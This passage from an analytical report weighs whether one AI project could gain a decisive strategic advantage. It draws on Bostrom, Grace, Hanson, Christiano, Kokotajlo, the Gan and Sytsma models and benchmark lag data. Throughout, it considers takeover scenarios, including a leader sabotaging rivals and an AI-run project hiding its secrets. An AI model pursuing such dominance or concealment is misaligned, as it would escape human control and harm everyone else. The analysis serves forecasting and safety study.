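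Diego Caleiro, another participant in the reading group, replies that a project could dominate the world without producing half of the world's output. It might only have to exceed some well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere. It could also end up with most of the world's wealth without creating it, by stealing from others faster than the world economy grew. Output is also a poor measure of a system that uses its gains internally. Someone who becomes 10,000 times better at building houses but builds only one, for personal use, adds nothing to the market.

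Christiano answers that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world. He thinks AI is better suited to production than to war, which also requires large investments in people and equipment. He thinks a government is much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm is to get away with stealing the world's resources. He sees one plausible route to sudden dominance, which would open if the relative value of resources changed abruptly. If AI research capacity suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. The change would have to be both abrupt and unexpected, which he considers unlikely, and he thinks clearer communication and decision-making could make it much less likely.

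Caleiro's narrower target seems the better test of domination, and Christiano partly accepts it when he compares the team with the world's militaries. But that comparison shows only the scale of the resources involved, not what the project could do with them, and matching military spending would not by itself defeat anyone.

### Comparing a project with other AI researchers

The 10,000-fold requirement also seems too demanding because staying ahead in AI only means outperforming the other people who are improving it, and most of the world economy does something else. A few companies now train the most capable models and employ many of the people who know how to do it. If one company did 20% of the world's frontier AI research, a fourfold gain in its research productivity would let it match the other 80%. *Situational Awareness* envisages a far larger gain, with hundreds of millions of automated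 researchers where there are now relatively few human ones.

A few firms dominate AI research, which answers the objection that one project would be too small to compete with the world, at least in that field. The project would still have to turn its research lead into power over people who do other things. Several of the leading firms are also similar in size. If one of them can gain fourfold by automating its research, the next can probably do the same a few months later, so the field's concentration is no reason to expect one firm to dominate the others.

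### Grace's ten steps

In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace breaks Bostrom's case for a fairly rapid takeoff into ten steps. In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or stay level when AI reaches human level.
3. The optimization power going into AI research will rise after AI reaches human level.
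4. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will stay high for a while before the crossover.
5. A high ratio before the crossover will produce explosive growth, or else the crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI will therefore reach the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster as the system becomes more capable.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
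9. A system at the crossover will therefore become superintelligent within minutes to years.
10. Human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Step 1 is a definition, and steps 6, 9 and 10 follow from the others. Grace cites pages of the chapter for steps 2, 3 and 7 but not for 4, 5 and 8, and she notes that the argument seems to use some assumptions Bostrom doesn't state. She does not think the argument holds, and she considers step 5 the most controversial.

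Steps 2 to 4 establish only that AI would improve faster than before. A project might double its pace and still be many years from the crossover, the point at which it supplies most of its own improvement. Step 5 rules this out, either because progress would already be explosive or because the project would already be close to the crossover. Without step 5, the crossover might be decades away, and steps 7 to 9 describe only what would happen after it.

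A commenter on the same post argues that neither half of the step is obvious. Promising projects often attract more money and staff, but they don't normally grow until they contribute as much to their own progress as the whole world does. For AI to be different, either the increase in effort would have to be unusually large or the crossover unusually near. The commenter finds Bostrom's arguments too qualitative to establish either, but allows that his conclusion might still be true.

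Grace's Google example shows how far away the crossover could be. Searches take up only about 0.5% of employees' working hours, so even instant searches would save the company no more than that. AI could save a larger share of the work in AI research, since it might write the code, choose the experiments and interpret the results. But the remaining tasks could still limit the pace. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes, and in AI research the obvious candidate is the computing time that experiments need.

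Grace also looks for evidence that extra effort speeds up progress at all, as step 3 seems to assume. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply in developed countries around 1980, but she finds surprisingly little relationship between that funding and several measures of progress in the technology. Some of the progress curves are almost straight. This is only one example, which she says she didn't investigate further, and gene sequencing costs did fall steeply after a burst of public funding. Still, the renewable energy example is a reason not to assume that doubling a project's budget will double its progress.

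### How outside help would affect the nine months

The distance to the crossover also depends on how much outside help the project gets. Grace compares two hypothetical projects, each a tenth as large as the rest of the world and growing equally fast at first. One produces all its own improvements, while the other initially gets most of them from outside. The self-sufficient project takes off much sooner. The equation in Bostrom's Box 4 gives the same pattern. With outside effort fixed and an initial doubling time of about 16 months, the self-sufficient project's capability would reach infinity after about 24 months, while the other project would need 44 months just to reach its crossover.

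Outside effort may also grow. In the comments on chapter 5, Grace notes that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project. Suppose an AI system contributes a tenth as much to its own improvement as everyone else does, and its contribution doubles every six months. If everyone else's contribution stays the same, the system's contribution overtakes it in 20 months. If everyone else's doubles every year, this takes 40 months. If everyone else's also doubles every six months, the system never catches up.

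In Bostrom's example, the follower and the leader each take nine months to reach their crossover. If outside research is speeding up, the follower should need less time than the leader, because it does the work six months later, when more outside help is available. Learning from the leader would shorten the work further.

In his best reply, in Box 4, Bostrom counts the work of a project's own staff separately from the rest of the world's. Even if the world has more research ability in total, he writes, a project may do more than the world to improve its own system, because most outside research isn't directed at that system. A project can also gather much of the relevant talent in one place, as the Manhattan Project did with physicists. This qualifies Grace's point. Before the crossover, most of the improvement must come from outside the AI system, but much of it could come from the project's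 own engineers, whose work the follower doesn't share.

The next table adds the size of the shared part to the example. It assumes that each project's own work proceeds at a constant rate and that both can use the same outside research, which keeps speeding up. It keeps Bostrom's dates for the leader and his figure of three months for the leader's final stretch. Each entry shows how long before the follower's crossover the leader would finish.

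| Share of progress from outside research at month 0 | Outside research doubles its pace every year | Outside research doubles its pace every six months |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.6 months | 1.9 months |
| Two thirds | 1.2 months | 0 months |

In Bostrom's original example, the leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. The leader keeps most of that margin if it relies mainly on its own staff. But if outside research supplies two thirds of the progress and doubles its pace every six months, the follower needs only six months instead of nine to reach the crossover, and gets there just as the leader finishes. The nine-month figure is most reliable for a secretive project with a large staff and an unusual technical approach, and least reliable if the field publishes freely and the leading systems are much alike.

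Rapid progress elsewhere could even delay the crossover until after the takeoff ends. Bostrom measures strong superintelligence against humanity in 2014, so that threshold is fixed, but the crossover depends on how much other people, with whatever AI tools they have, are contributing at the time. If their contribution rose fast enough, the leading system could become strongly superintelligent while still getting most of its improvement from others. The example would then not include the final three months of self-driven growth, which are Bostrom's reason for expecting the gap to open so quickly.

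### What Hanson and Christiano have said since

Hanson still doubts that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. In a later blog post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he distinguishes foom, the sudden rise of one small system, from the ordinary process by which each generation slowly loses control of the world to the next. In 2023 he argued again that a foom would need a technology that advanced in very large jumps, improved abilities broadly and stayed secret within one project for a long time. Each of these is rare, he wrote, and the combination is rarer still. This argument is weaker if the three tend to occur together, and a company that made a large and broadly useful advance would have more reason than usual to keep it secret.

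Hanson expects the next great change in growth to spread across the economy over about a decade, a forecast he bases on earlier shifts such as the beginnings of farming and industry. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions why that trend should continue. It argues that someone who wanted to know whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity should work out the physical and economic effects instead of extending a historical trend. This is a fair criticism of the ten-year figure, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question about feedback, which is already about causes.

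Christiano's later work also fits his earlier position. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* gives the definition of slow takeoff associated with Christiano, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the recent rate, so such a takeoff would still transform the economy. It would also give AI time to spread before the fastest growth began. But the definition covers total output, and one company could in principle collect most of the gains. In 2014 Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the world did not expect the rise. If the rise was slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception.

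## What happens to a lead when followers learn from the leader

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could come to dominate even if AI transformed the world gradually. The project would not have to outgrow the rest of the world if it could use everyone else's discoveries while keeping its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step in the argument because he had overlooked that a leader's advantage in knowledge can grow while its lead in time shrinks.

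### Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

Kokotajlo starts from Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. During the industrial era, he argues, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Warships went out of date so quickly that one new ship could defeat a whole fleet of the older type. At that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as 30 years did then. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over in such a future.

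In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader begins a year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months. He writes that six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. But with a speedup of 10 to 100 times, six months should equal 5 to 50 years. It would equal 30 years only if progress were 60 times as fast, so even on his assumptions a six-month lead would be decisive only if the speedup were in the upper part of that range.

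Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how a lead could last. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard and everything published, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even though the others together discover more. A project with more ideas finds new ones faster, so the gap between the leader's hoard and the others' widens. Kokotajlo doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research did, since they depend on people and institutions that would change more slowly. He also thought that investors or a government could support a secretive project for several years, as AI companies already went years without a profit.

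A few months later he noticed that he had mistakenly treated a lead measured in ideas as a lead measured in time. He explains the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

If every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed. Bostrom illustrates this with two cyclists, and Kokotajlo with two identical cars accelerating down the same highway ramp. The cars stay three seconds apart, but the distance between them grows.

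The time lead shrinks if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries. In the car analogy, public research is a strong wind that pushes both cars forward equally. Kokotajlo gives no worked figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose each project gains 100 ideas a year at first and the leader has 300 more than the follower, which puts it three years ahead. Public research then speeds up until each project gains about 1,000 ideas a year. The leader also discovers slightly more in-house than the follower, which widens its lead to 400 ideas. At the new pace, the follower can gain 400 ideas in about five months, so the leader's time lead has fallen from 36 months to five even though its lead in ideas has grown. A six-month lead that shrank in the same proportion would end at less than a month.

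Kokotajlo was right that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs. In this example, the 3,000 ideas that would take 30 years at the old pace take three years at the new one. But the leader is only 400 ideas ahead. The lead it has and the lead it needs have shrunk by nearly the same factor, so faster progress has hardly helped it. As Kokotajlo puts it, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

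In Bostrom's example, followers would learn from the leader mainly during the nine months before the crossover, so a six-month lead would be most at risk then.

Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a gradual takeoff and that leads of this length are fairly common. He now doubts that a project could keep its lead when most progress happened elsewhere, but he guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years probably could. He also imagines a company taking over a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. Christiano, whom he quotes, agrees that a major power could pull ahead of the others and win a war, but doubts that a company could.

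### When a follower is too far behind to copy

The wind in Kokotajlo's analogy helps every project equally, however far behind it is. Bostrom doubts that followers would benefit so evenly. He accepts that imitation holds leaders back, but he compares a distant follower to a cyclist who has dropped too far back to shelter behind the riders in front. Such a project might not understand the leader's latest work well enough to use it. The leader might also have moved to a different technical foundation, so its newer inventions would not work on the follower's older systems. A leader far enough ahead might even be able to sabotage its rivals or stop leaks.

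Bostrom adds that an AI system could keep its secrets more easily than a human organization as it grows. Companies struggle to protect trade secrets partly because their employees have their own interests. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, so a project run by such a system could expand without adding people who might leave or reveal its secrets.

A follower six months behind would normally have little trouble understanding the leader's methods. It might have much more trouble if AI had sped up research tenfold, since six months would then equal five years of progress at the old pace. But the follower would have capable AI systems of its own to help it study the leader's work, and Bostrom does not say how large a gap would be too large for them to bridge. His argument gives a reason to expect copying to become less effective late in the race, when the gap widens fastest,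 but it does not establish when that would happen.

### Why a six-month lead might take twelve months to close

The race model by Gan gives copying a definite rate. The follower makes some progress through its own research, at a speed *a*. It also learns from the leader, closing a fixed share, *δ*, of the capability gap, *G*, each month. Its total progress per month is

*a* + *δG*

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed:

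d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*)

With a starting gap of *G*₀, the solution is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*

Setting *G*(*t*) to zero gives the catch-up time, which is how long the follower needs to reach the halted leader:

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*)

If the leader halts, the follower can take much longer than the time lead to catch up. For example, a follower that is 60 units behind and advancing at 10 units a month, the same pace as the leader, is six months behind. Each month, it gains eight units by learning from the leader and two from its own research. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so the follower's progress slows toward two units a month.

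| Gap remaining | Learned from the leader per month | Own research per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 30 units | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 15 units | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Almost none | Almost none | 2 | 2 |

The share *δ* is 8/60, or about 13% a month, and the formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months. The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months, but it needs another six to close the rest, mostly through its own research.

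This affects how long a leader could stop to make its systems safe. Aschenbrenner assumes that a six-month pause would use up a six-month lead. In this example, the leader would still be about 19 units ahead after such a pause. It could also slow down and stay ahead. If it advanced by six units a month instead of ten, the gap would settle at 30 units. The follower would overtake it only if the leader's pace stayed below two units a month.

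The extra time depends on how much the follower relies on the leader. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as computing power and AI improve, a follower that gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader needs 12 months to catch up. At 41% it needs 7.6 months, and if it learns nothing from the leader it needs six. A follower that is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader, but has as much computing power, needs 4.4 months. It catches up faster because it has more computing power than the leader had when making the same progress.

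A long catch-up time is therefore a sign of a weak follower. Of two rivals that are both six months behind, the one that had been copying the leader would have more trouble if the leader stopped producing anything to copy. Catch-up times also shrink during a pause if both sides keep adding computers. Gan's follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of an agreed pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

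### Where the follower stands when the leader finishes

The leader in Bostrom's example keeps going, so the more relevant question is how far learning would bring the follower by the time the leader finished. On Gan's capability scale, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower starts slightly below 0, at the level the leader had reached six months earlier, and its level, *F*ᵦ, changes each month by

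d*F*ᵦ/d*t* = 0.0016 × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*F*ᵦ + 0.106 × (*F* − *F*ᵦ)

Here *F* is the leader's level and *t* is the time in months. The first term is the follower's own research, which speeds up as its computing power and its AI improve. The second is what it learns from the leader.

The figures in the next table come from solving this equation numerically with Gan's parameters. Gan does not report these figures. For comparison, the third column shows a follower that repeats the leader's path exactly six months late.

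| Month | Leader | Follower on the leader's path | Follower in Gan's model | Time lead over Gan's follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.058 | −0.058 | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.001 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 5.7 months |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 5.4 months |
| 18 | 1 | 0.294 | 0.355 | 4.9 months |

When the leader finishes, Gan's follower is at about 0.355, compared with 0.294 for a follower on the leader's path. Its time lag has shrunk by about a month, but the capability gap has still grown elevenfold, from 0.058 to 0.645, instead of about twelvefold. The leader covers half the scale in its last three months, and a follower that closes about a tenth of the gap each month cannot keep up.

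Gan's follower depends on copying more than the comparison suggests. With only its own research, it would still be just below 0 at month 18. A follower would need much stronger research of its own to repeat the leader's path without help.

This dependence also matters after the leader finishes at month 18. A follower on the leader's path would reach 1 six months later, at month 24. Gan's follower is closer at month 18 but would need nine to ten months, because it has less to learn as it approaches the leader. Copying would thus leave the leader with a smaller advantage at the finish but more time as the only project at that level. In Bostrom's terms, the leader would have more time to act against its rival.

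Nearly all of these results depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, and that AI at the top of the scale makes research ten times as fast as AI at the bottom. Gan then chooses the follower's research speed and the rate of learning to reproduce the lag and the catch-up time. Because the catch-up time is an input, the model is not evidence that a follower would need 12 months. It shows that a follower that kept pace with a leader and still needed 12 months to catch up would have to get most of its progress from that leader.

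Gan also assumes that a follower learns more each month as the gap widens, without limit. Bostrom rejects this assumption, and his objection could easily reverse the result. If the follower stopped learning from the leader once the gap passed 0.3, which happens soon after month 15, it would be at only about 0.22 when the leader finished, nearly eight months behind instead of five. Learning shortens the time lead in Gan's model only if the follower can still absorb the leader's work in the final three months, when that work is changing fastest.

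### When a lead pays for itself

A leader can also use better AI to earn income and acquire more computers, which a follower cannot simply copy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, studies this possibility by modeling two rival economies. In the model, a decisive economic advantage is a lead that widens through economic feedback until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

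The model includes several gaps between the two sides. The technology gap, *x*, measures how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap, *z*, measures how much more widely its economy uses AI. A hardware gap can limit deployment because AI runs on computers, and a capital gap matters when investment responds slowly. Together these determine the income gap. Sytsma measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the two sides are equal.

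After any initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the main equations are

d*x*/d*t* = −*px* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *qz*

The rates *p* and *q* describe how quickly the follower closes each gap through imitation and its own investment. The other two describe feedback. Wider use of AI generates experience that improves the technology, at a rate *β*, and better technology encourages wider use, at a rate *ρ*. If *p* and *q* are both positive, the gaps close when

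*pq* > *βρ*

The gaps grow if *βρ* is greater than *pq*. For example, suppose *p* and *q* are both 0.2 a year, so *pq* is 0.04 and each gap would halve in about three and a half years without feedback. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, *βρ* is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, *βρ* is 0.09 and even a tiny lead keeps growing. A leader can therefore pull away while its technology is constantly leaking to its rival.

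When hardware is scarce, a different feedback loop can have the same effect. The leader spends part of its extra income on computers, runs more AI on them, learns from running it, and earns still more. The scarcity slows the leader at first but can later hold back the follower, which has less money to spend on hardware.

The gap also grows if *p* is negative. The leader's better AI then speeds up the leader's research by more than imitation helps the follower, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. This is a much stronger condition than ordinary exponential growth, because the ratio between the two projects' technology levels no longer stays constant and its logarithm grows exponentially. At the extreme value Sytsma considers, a twofold lead in technology would become fourfold in 1.4 years, 16-fold in 2.8 and 256-fold in 4.2, even without help from deployment.

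Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start in these runs lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which the leader's advantages grow for reasons outside the model, so it is not the same as a time lead. For instance, if the leader's technology improved faster than the follower's by 0.5 logarithmic units a year, it would be about 28% ahead after six months. The table shows the outcomes after 20 years when investment responds quickly.

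| Head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but income ratio stays below 100 | Income ratio reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

In this model, the length of the head start affects how large the gap becomes but makes almost no difference to whether it closes. Similarly, with a six-month head start, slower investment reduces the share of runs that reach a hundredfold income ratio from 52.8% to 44.8% but hardly changes the share in which the gap closes. Doubling a lead from six months to a year matters much less than whether the feedback is stronger than imitation.

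The high share of diverging runs depends on the range Sytsma chose for −*p*, so it is not an estimate of how likely divergence is. Sytsma draws −*p* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the runs have self-reinforcing technology from the start, and the gap must grow in all of them. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold income ratio, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology from the start. The hardware loop produced 80 of the other 82, and the loop between technology and deployment produced two. By a rough calculation, 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold ratio, compared with 5% of the rest. Economic feedback can therefore produce extreme dominance without an intelligence explosion, but in these simulations it rarely does so within 20 years.

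Followers in Sytsma's simulations also learn slowly. Even at the fastest rate, imitation alone would take more than two years to halve the technology gap. At Gan's rate of 10.6% a month, a gap would halve in about six and a half months. The two scales differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the learning rate strongly affects whether the gap can close. With *q* at 0.2 and a typical *p* of 0.15, the gap can close only if *βρ* is below 0.03. A *p* of about 1.3, which corresponds to Gan's rate, would raise that limit to about 0.26.

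The follower's chances of recovering also depend on why it is falling behind. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower can respond once the leader's income is five times its own. One response is to restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand its hardware. Among runs where the leader's income would otherwise have reached a hundred times the follower's, medium-strength restrictions prevent this in 67.5% of those without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 6.2% of those with it. Restricting where the leader can sell and use its AI works less well, with success rates of 14.5% and 0.6%, respectively.

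The runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold income ratio, so we can learn little from Sytsma's model about the three months in which Bostrom's leader finishes its takeoff. The model is more relevant if the leader finishes without disabling its rivals and the two sides keep competing. However, the rates stay constant for the whole 20 years, and Sytsma notes that the gap would stop growing at some very large size if followers learned disproportionately faster as it widened.

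### Using the leader's own model against it

A follower might not need to understand the leader's methods if it could use the leader's product. Suppose a company uses each of its models to help build the next, and sells access to the third. A rival could pay to use that model to help build a fourth. The rival would avoid most of the cost of developing the earlier models, and might finish before the leader finished its own fourth model. Self-improving AI would then give the leader less of an advantage than people often assume, because competitors could use the same model to build their next one.

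The leader could prevent this by keeping its best models for its own research. It could sell weaker models, or models good at only a few tasks, and limit how much outsiders could use them, since automated research would need a lot of computing time. It could also hide its models' reasoning, which rivals might otherwise use as training data. OpenAI already withholds the full reasoning of some models for this purpose. The leader would lose fewer sales by briefly delaying each release than by never selling the model.

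Gan's equation can give a rough idea of how much it would help the leader to hold back its models. In the original version, the follower does research with its own AI and reaches 0.355 by month 18. If it could use the leader's newest model as soon as that model existed, it would reach about 0.40. If the leader held each model back for three months, the follower would reach only about 0.365, so the delay would remove about four fifths of the benefit. The benefit is small because Gan's follower has so little computing power for research. A rival with as many chips as the leader would gain much more from the same model.

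Stealing the model would help the follower far more than renting it. If Gan's follower stole the leader's current model at month 15, it would catch up at once. But at equal capability its research would run at only about 13% of the leader's pace, so it would then start to fall behind again. By the same calculation, when the leader reached 1 three months later, the follower would be at about 0.59, a little over two months behind. A thief that matched the leader's computing power and skill in using it could stay level to the end.

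## How long leads have lasted in AI and in earlier technology races

Six months is well within the range of leads in earlier technology races. In Box 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six Cold War military and space achievements, with the approximate time the second superpower took to match the first. The last column of the table below subtracts three months from each lag, which is the length of the final stretch in his worked example.

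| Achievement | Lag | Margin over a three-month final stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months | 46 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months | 33 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months | 1 month |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month | Minus 2 months |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months | 1 month |
| Multiple-warhead missile | 60 months | 57 months |

Five of the six lags are longer than three months. A leader with one of those leads at the crossover would finish before its rival reached the crossover, while a leader with the one-month lead in human spaceflight would not. But two of the five lags are only four months, so only three of the six are longer than six months. Those three are all at least three years, so the median of 20 months is not close to any of the lags.

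Some of these figures depend heavily on the choice of milestone. The one-month lag in human spaceflight runs from Yuri Gagarin's orbit in April 1961 to Alan Shepard's flight in May, which reached space but not orbit. The United States first put an astronaut into orbit in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb runs from the first American test to the first Soviet test of a two-stage weapon. The Soviet Union had tested a simpler bomb, which got part of its energy from fusion, only nine months after the American test.

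The sample also contains few independent cases, because all of them come from one rivalry between two governments and the three short lags come from closely related rocket programs. The Soviet Union used versions of one rocket, the R-7, as its first intercontinental missile and to launch its first satellite and first cosmonaut. The fission bomb took longer partly because a follower had to build reactors and chemical plants to make plutonium, a delay that a rival AI company doesn't face if it already has its computers.

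Grace asked her reading group how useful these cases were for thinking about AI, and Caleiro answered that weapons were a better comparison than space projects, which he saw as largely for show. Three of the four weapons leads lasted at least three years, so counting only weapons would make long leads look more common. Grace also suggested studying the gaps between modern software projects, which would be a closer match to AI.

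Public dates can also give a false picture of who was ahead. Bostrom's example is cryptography, where researchers in intelligence agencies made discoveries years before anyone published them. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption method now known as RSA, which three researchers in the United States invented independently in 1977. The British government kept his work secret until 1997, so for twenty years outsiders thought the US researchers had been first. GCHQ's lead of about four years didn't give it anything like a decisive advantage, but a hidden lead of that length in AI would be far longer than the six months considered in this report.

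### How test scores become months

AI companies release models so often that outsiders can measure how far one company trails another. Researchers convert test scores into a time lag by finding when the leader's models first reached the follower's current score.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method comes from school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. If a model has capability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of success is

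1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the results and converts capability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then fits one trend line to the best US models and another to the best Chinese ones. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro performs much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

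Companies release models at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier frontier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that matching the follower to the better of the two understates the lag, while matching it to the worse one overstates it. The blogger prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

The choice of comparison model can change the estimated lag by several months. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6. That falls between GPT-5, released in August 2025 (150.0), and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November (153.5). Kimi K2.6 is about five months behind if matched with Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if matched with GPT-5.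 In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb uses the kind of match that gives the shorter lag, the earliest proprietary model that scored at least as high. By this measure, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026.

Epoch found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of estimates made by randomly resampling the benchmark results. If Epoch had instead required the central estimate of its score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

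The average gap in scores over the same period was eight points. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take almost seven months. Epoch also compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Eight points can therefore correspond to anything from four months to more than eight. The three-month margin in Bostrom's example is smaller than that range.

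### The gap between the leading companies

A leading American company's closest rival is normally another American company. The next table shows how many months each company's best public model was behind first place at the end of April 2026, based on Epoch's data and a conversion rate of 14 points a year. It also includes Moonshot for comparison.

| Company and model | Score | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
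| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | Leader |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 months |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 months |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 months |

The order of the first four is uncertain because Epoch's ranges overlap. GPT-5.5 Pro's range is about 156 to 167, and Claude Opus 4.7's is about 153 to 164. The gaps were also small in the autumn. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on its own index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57, and Google's best model 50.

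These gaps are too short for Bostrom's example. If the leader were 2.3 months ahead and the final stretch took three months, its nearest rival would have passed the crossover about three weeks before the leader finished. A six-month lead better describes the gap between American and Chinese companies.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. CAISI's estimate is similar, at eight months, but developers' own estimates are smaller. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's researchers, in their technical paper, put V4 three to six months behind the best models. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as models only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

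Much of the disagreement comes from public tests, whose questions developers can study and train for. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models are four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with private data. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although the company had not yet released its weights. The two versions of the index use different tests, so a gap four times as large in points doesn't mean a lead four times as long, but the increase also suggests that public tests understate the lead.

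The lag also varies by skill. Britain's AI Security Institute measured it for computer attacks and defenses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results.

| Test | Date | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
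| Simulated attack on a company network | July 2026 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Combined cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind on planning and carrying out a 32-step attack than on short separate tasks. AISI regards the long attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. But AI research also requires long sequences of steps, so the larger lag may better indicate how far behind a follower would be in automating it.

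The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 produced the widest disagreement. It beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one of Arena's text rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited this as a sign that the American lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. A week after the release, British and American government testers reported much weaker results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never managed to run its own code, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. A model can therefore match the leaders in conversation but be far behind them in a skill that could matter for attacking a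 rival.

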